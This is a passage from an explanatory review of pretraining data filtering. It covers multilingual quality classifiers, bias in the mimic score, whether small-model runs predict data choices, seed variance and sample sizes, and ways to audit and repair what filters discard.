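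Developers sometimes accept these losses on purpose. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) sets low thresholds for blocking entire websites with suspect language, and reports that its blocklist includes many harmless sites.

Using a separate threshold for each language would stop one language from crowding out another, but it wouldn't improve the ranking within a language. If CLIP scores for Thai captions are mostly noise, keeping the top 30% of Thai pairs would preserve the amount of Thai data without selecting the best pairs.

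### One classifier for many languages

Many languages have too few good examples to train a quality classifier. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) pooled examples from many languages to try to get around this. They converted each document into an embedding with a multilingual model, trained a small classifier on the embeddings, and then trained language models with 1 billion weights on the selected text. The table gives average test accuracy.

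| Language | Share kept | No filter | Classifier for that language | Multilingual classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 10% | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.4% |
| Spanish | 10% | 36.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| French | 10% | 39.5% | 40.9% | 40.6% |
| Arabic | 56% | – | 37.1% | 37.6% |

Filtering clearly helped in the three languages with an unfiltered baseline. The evidence for pooling languages is weaker, because changing the random seed used to sample the classifier's training data moved the French result by 0.8 points and the Arabic result by 0.3.

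The best retention rate differed between languages. Keeping 15% of the French text instead of 10% raised the multilingual classifier's result to 42.1%. In Arabic, where less text was available, keeping 10% or 20% meant repeating the kept text several times and gave worse results than keeping 56%. The paper's abstract reports a 1.2-point gain for French, but that gain is measured between the multilingual classifier at 15% and the French one at 10%, so some or all of it could come from keeping more text.

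A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic selected French text at least as well as the French classifier did (41.5% against 40.9%). The two ranked French documents similarly (correlation 0.88). Turki and colleagues hoped to find a shared notion of quality across languages, but they acknowledge that the classifiers may instead detect shared formatting, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles or of instructions with answers.

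If a single classifier scores the same format highly in every language, it could discard informal writing in dozens of them. The study measured test accuracy but didn't check which dialects or regions remained after filtering, so its results don't show whether this happens.

Turki and colleagues retrained the French classifier to reject fluent pages from the third quarter of its own ranking, which they considered well written but uninformative. Average accuracy rose from 40.9% to 41.7%, but the change might make the problem worse, because some of those pages may be the ordinary writing that an audit would be meant to protect. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) instead predicts several properties of each text, on the grounds that educational value alone isn't enough.

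### Can later training restore what was lost?

Lucy and colleagues point out that some people don't want a company to train on their work at all, so removing it isn't always harmful. When removal does cause harm, a developer might hope to repair it by training on the missing data later.

Pouget and colleagues tested this by switching their English-only models to the translated global data partway through training. When the last sixth of training used global data, accuracy on world landmarks rose from 43.8% to 46.2%, closing a little under half of the gap with the model trained on global data throughout. When the last third used it, accuracy reached 49.2%, almost closing the gap. The researchers conclude that later training isn't enough, and across their tests it gave a poor trade-off with ImageNet accuracy. On landmarks, though, the loss looks largely reversible if a developer uses global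 data for the last third of training, which is much longer than ordinary fine-tuning usually takes.

The reverse order preserved more of both abilities. A model trained on global data first, then on English data for the last sixth of training, scored 45.9% on landmarks and 70.3% on ImageNet. The ImageNet score was about the same as with English-only training.

The evidence for text is less direct. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes a test in which native speakers of several English dialects judged answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They found more stereotyping and condescension in answers to prompts written in minority dialects. Fine-tuning had not removed the problem from either chatbot. But the test doesn't show that data filters caused it, and newer models may behave differently.

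### Which of these problems could affect the mimic score?

Nobody appears to have published an audit of this kind for the mimic score. The score doesn't use language identification, so those errors would matter only if a developer ran a language identification filter first. The other three mechanisms could all apply.

The reference model could introduce bias if its own training examples were skewed. In the main DataComp experiments, CLIP scores helped to choose those examples, so the model probably saw mostly English captions and may score captions in other languages less accurately. Huang and colleagues kept the top 30% of the whole pool, which would magnify any difference in average scores between groups.

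The formula itself could also favor the language that dominated the reference's training data. Suppose one weight in a layer is used for English captions and another for Turkish ones. The reference was trained mostly on English, so the target vector is (9, 1). An English pair with a negative gradient of (1, 0) gets a mimic score of 0.99, while a Turkish pair with (0, 1) gets only 0.11. Both pairs would move the model toward the reference, and their gradients are equally long, but the English pair scores nine times as high because the English weight is further from its value in the reference.

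The imbalance fades if the model learns English first. Once it reaches (8, 0), the target vector is (1, 1), and the two pairs score the same. A filter built from scores early in training could therefore remove more Turkish pairs than one built from later scores. The effect might be much smaller in real layers, which don't separate languages this neatly. It should be fairly easy to check, because Hong and colleagues published their audit code and used the same small DataComp pool as Huang and colleagues.

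## How can a filter be tested before it is used?

A developer can see what a filter removes by running it on a sample of the pool. To see whether the filter leads to a better model, they have to train a model on the filtered data, and doing this at full size for every candidate filter is too expensive. Most tests therefore use small models, and the results may not hold for large ones.

### Do small models pick the right data?

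Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often results from small models predict which training data will be better for a larger one. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on each of 25 text collections with different sources, quality filters and rules for removing duplicates. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better 1-billion-weight model, judged by average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Results at 150 million weights predicted the better collection about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a model of that size took about 2% of the compute needed for a 1-billion-weight model. Extrapolating from several small sizes was no more accurate for the same compute.

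The 80% is an average over easy and hard pairs. Two settings of the same classifier are probably much harder to tell apart than a raw crawl and a strictly filtered one, and a developer tuning a filter mostly has to compare hard pairs.

How the developer scores the small models also matters. Suppose a model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.10 to 0.20, while its probability for a wrong answer stays at 0.30. The model has improved, but it still gets the question wrong, so its accuracy doesn't change. On two programming tests, the small models' accuracy was almost useless for predicting the winner, but the probability they gave to correct answers predicted it about 80% of the time. Using probability instead of accuracy didn't help with mathematics.

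*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to choose tests in advance. For each test, the method divides the spread of scores among models trained on different data by the noise, which is how much one model's score fluctuates over its last few checkpoints. This ratio explained 63% of the variation in how well tests predicted which training data was better, while neither number was much use alone. Averaging a model's score over its last few checkpoints reduces the noise without extra training.

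The training settings can change the result too. Researchers usually train on every data set with the same settings, but a developer would tune the final model's settings to the chosen data set. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared DCLM's filtered text with a version that had stricter limits on repetition. A model with 125 million weights did better when trained on the original text at one learning rate, but the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher rate.

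Their explanation uses the same expansion that relates influence scores to changes in loss. One training step lowers the loss on a test text by about

$$\eta a - \tfrac12 \eta^2 c,$$

where a measures how well the training and test gradients align, and c is the cost from curvature. Suppose data set A has a = 2 and c = 10, while B has a = 1.5 and c = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss more (0.0195 against 0.0149). At 0.2, B does (0.26 against 0.20).

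Wang and colleagues suggest training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, where the curvature term hardly matters. Across 23 data sets, this raised the rank correlation between small models and individually tuned larger ones from below 0.75 to above 0.92.

The formula alone doesn't justify the advice. In the example, A wins at every learning rate below 0.125, but B would win by 0.56 to 0.20 if each data set could use its own best rate. Wang and colleagues prove that low rates give the right ranking in a simplified kind of network, but for real language models they rely on measurements. They tested models with up to 1 billion weights, mostly by measuring the loss on a text collection called the Pile. Ten of the 23 data sets were mixtures of the Pile's own sources, which may have made them easier to rank.

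A small run is also a poor guide to how much text to keep. Larger models do better with looser filters, so a cut-off chosen with small models would be too strict. A small run can also hide the harm from repeating text. If the full run will go over its filtered text four times, a test with a hundredth of the training tokens should draw on a hundredth of the pool, so that it repeats text equally often. Wang and colleagues tested only single-pass training and describe the repeated case as an open problem.

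### No scoring method wins everywhere

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training sample affects what a model does. Influence scores are the main example. In the pretraining test, each method selected FineWeb documents for the last 200 steps of training a 1-billion-weight model, starting from an earlier or a later checkpoint. The table gives the trained models' average accuracy on seven tests.

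| Selection method | From step 10,000 | From step 30,000 | Compute, relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.7% | 49.8% | 1 |
| Shared words (BM25) | 47.5% | 50.3% | 1 |
| Similar internal representations | 47.5% | 50.2% | 4.3 |
| Similar gradients | 47.6% | 50.3% | 11 |
| MATES | 47.8% | 50.1% | 1.13 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 47.7% | 50.6% | 1.07 |

Every method beat random selection, but comparing gradients took 11 times the compute and did no better than counting shared words. To keep the selections varied, Jiao and colleagues added random noise to the scores before taking the top documents. The table uses the best noise level for each method, so the leads over random may be slightly overstated. With poorly chosen noise levels, some methods did worse than random.

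In the fine-tuning test, LESS scored below the average of three random selections on all three benchmarks, though by only 0.1 or 0.2 points on two of them. Gradient methods did better at a different task, tracing facts in a model's output back to the training examples they were learned from. A score's success at another task is therefore weak evidence that it will select good training data.

### How many runs does a small difference need?

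Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing LESS, Selecting Better*, measured how much the random seed affects a fine-tuning result. They trained a 4-billion-weight model three times on each of four selections of 1,000 examples, changing only the seed. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 0.0425. On one selection, accuracy ranged from 0.577 to 0.666.

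Suppose a developer wants to know whether one filter beats another by 0.01 and trains n models with each. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation between runs. For a difference of 0.01 to equal two standard errors,

$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{0.01^2} = \frac{8\times 0.0425^2}{0.01^2} \approx 145.$$

That is 145 runs for each filter. Even then, a true difference of 0.01 would pass the two-standard-error test only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to widen it. Passing 80% of the time takes about 290 runs for each filter. A true difference of 0.05 would pass half the time with only six.

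These numbers are for fine-tuning on a small set and scoring a single test. Pretraining results usually vary less, especially when they average several tests. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.02 on most individual tests for some of their 1-billion-weight models. If ten tests each had a standard deviation of 0.02 and varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.0063.

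| Result | Standard deviation | Runs per filter to detect 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, GSM8K | 0.0425 | 145 |
| Pretraining, one test, high end | 0.02 | 32 |
| Pretraining, average of ten such tests | 0.0063 | 4 |
| Pretraining, average of eight French tests | about 0.002 | 1 |

The last row comes from Turki and colleagues, who retrained one French model with a new seed and found that its average changed by 0.3 points. Two runs give only a very rough standard deviation, so this result doesn't show that training once is enough. Training the classifier on a different sample changed the French result more than twice as much. To learn how well a filtering method works, a developer should therefore rebuild the filter as well as retrain the model for each repeat.

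A confidence interval can leave out the variation between training runs. Su and colleagues also tried a version of their method that saves compute by reusing old gradients. It scored 4.3 points below the full version, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 5.5 points. That interval accounts for the choice of test questions but not for retraining, and 4.3 points is about one standard deviation between training runs.

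### Counting what is left of each group

Checking retention by group takes no training at all. Suppose a filter keeps 30% of a pool of a million documents, and 10% of the pool is about farming. If the filter keeps only 15% of the farming pages, they make up 15,000 of the 300,000 documents that remain. Their share has fallen from 10% to 5%. In general,

$$\text{new share} = \text{old share}\times\frac{\text{group's retention rate}}{\text{overall retention rate}}.$$

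A fairly small sample is enough to make a gap this large obvious. With 2,000 farming pages, two standard errors on the 15% come to about 1.6 points. The gap might not show up in the average test score, since few benchmarks include farming questions.

The labels are the least reliable part of this test, as they were in the audits of dialect. If half the pages labelled as farming were a random mix of other pages, the filter would appear to keep 23% of the group instead of 15%. Spam mislabelled as farming would make the percentage appear too low. A developer should check some of the labels by hand.

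### Reading the discarded pages

A low retention rate may be justified if a group contains a lot of junk, and the simplest way to check is to read some of what the filter discarded. Turki and colleagues read the 25 highest-ranked and 25 lowest-ranked documents for each classifier, along with the 20 that rose most and the 20 that fell most in rank when they switched classifiers. The last two groups are useful because they show where the classifiers disagree. The bottom 25 are less useful, since almost any filter would drop them. I would rather read pages just below the cut-off and a random sample of everything discarded.

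Reading a sample of discarded pages can reveal a group that nobody thought to label, but it can't rule out a loss of good pages. If a person reads 100 random discarded pages and finds no good ones, up to about 3% of the discarded pages could still be good. If the filter keeps 10% of the pool, those lost pages would equal more than a quarter of what it kept. Human readers also judge by a proxy, since they can't see what a page would teach a model.

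### What is the score responding to?

The most basic control is a random selection of the same size. It needs repeating because random selections vary too. Su and colleagues drew three pools, each with 5,000 GSM8K training problems and 5,000 general instructions from the Dolly collection. Models trained on 1,000 random examples from each pool scored 0.529, 0.282 and 0.355 on GSM8K. A developer who used only the first pool would have had a much harder baseline to beat than one who used only the second.

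A second control uses random examples with the same lengths as the filter's choices. In the same experiment, the top 1,000 examples by influence score were all GSM8K problems, mostly short ones, and models trained on them averaged 0.263. Models trained on random examples averaged 0.323 when the lengths were matched and 0.389 when they were not. This suggests that the narrow range of lengths caused about half of the drop from 0.389 to 0.263. The evidence is weak, though, because the length-matched examples did better than the unmatched ones in one of the three pools. Matching the lengths also raised the share of GSM8K problems, to 77% and 84% in the two pools for which Su and colleagues report the mix.

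A test needs a separate control for format, because gradients can match on answer format more than on content. Jiao and colleagues tested this by using attribution methods to find a few harmful examples among 10,000 harmless ones, then adding harmful requests with safe refusals as decoys. For an 8-billion-weight model, the detection score fell from 0.989 to 0.585 for the method that compares internal representations, and from 0.627 to 0.372 for LESS. The score for Llama Guard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful content, barely changed (0.782 to 0.766). A developer could similarly test a quality filter with pages that have the right style but no useful content.

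Swapping the reference model shows how much the results depend on that choice. BETR ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, and its developers tried it with four embedding models. Accuracy was between 61.9% and 62.5% with three of them and 60.1% with the fourth. A similar test of the mimic score should use reference models trained from separate random initializations, which the published seed test did not do.

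After a swap, the developer should compare the documents kept as well as the accuracy. DCLM's classifier and a version of BETR aimed at a wide range of benchmarks produced models with nearly identical scores, but agreed on only 32% of their top documents. Two versions of BETR agreed on 47% and produced models with different strengths. So the developer can't conclude from low agreement that one of the filters is bad, or from similar accuracy that they keep the same documents.

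### Remedies that researchers have tried

The largest improvement came from quotas, which raised average accuracy from 0.263 to 0.553. Su and colleagues took half of the 1,000 examples from GSM8K and half from Dolly, divided each half evenly among four ranges of length, and used the influence scores only to choose within each range. Random selection averaged 0.389 and also takes about half its examples from each source, so most of the lead over it must come from the scores. Selection with quotas beat random selection in all three pools.

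Both kinds of quota seem to matter. In one pool, on 200 test questions, length quotas alone scored 0.100, source quotas alone scored 0.410, and the two together scored 0.655. A web crawl doesn't come divided into two sources, but the researchers also grouped the examples automatically by their gradients, which recovered the two sources almost perfectly. Selection using these groups scored 0.579 in the one pool they tested, against 0.529 for random selection, a lead of only about one standard deviation.

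Setting a separate threshold for each language has a smaller and less consistent effect. With Turki and colleagues' multilingual classifier, keeping 15% of the text instead of 10% helped in French, but it raised average accuracy by only 0.4 points in Spanish and lowered it by about 0.2 in Chinese. Only the French gain is clearly larger than the changes they saw when they changed the random seed. These results support testing the threshold in each language, but they don't show that a looser one is generally better.

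Combining several scores has helped little. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared filters on Nemotron-CC using models with 7 billion weights. An ensemble of classifiers reached 65.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 65.9% for a single DCLM-style classifier and 64.9% for no filter. The ensemble and the single classifier kept different amounts of text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining scores. Adding the mimic score to the CLIP score also made almost no difference.

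Another option is to train on broad data first and save the filtered data for the end, so that the model still trains on some of everything. Turki and colleagues propose this for the last 10–20% of training but haven't tried it. In a similar pretraining test in DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues used the selected documents only in the last 200 steps, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier beat random selection by 0.8 to 1.0 points. But they didn't compare this with filtering throughout, or check what happened to any group's writing. The best evidence is still from images, where Pouget and colleagues got a better balance between ImageNet and world landmarks by saving the English-only data for last.
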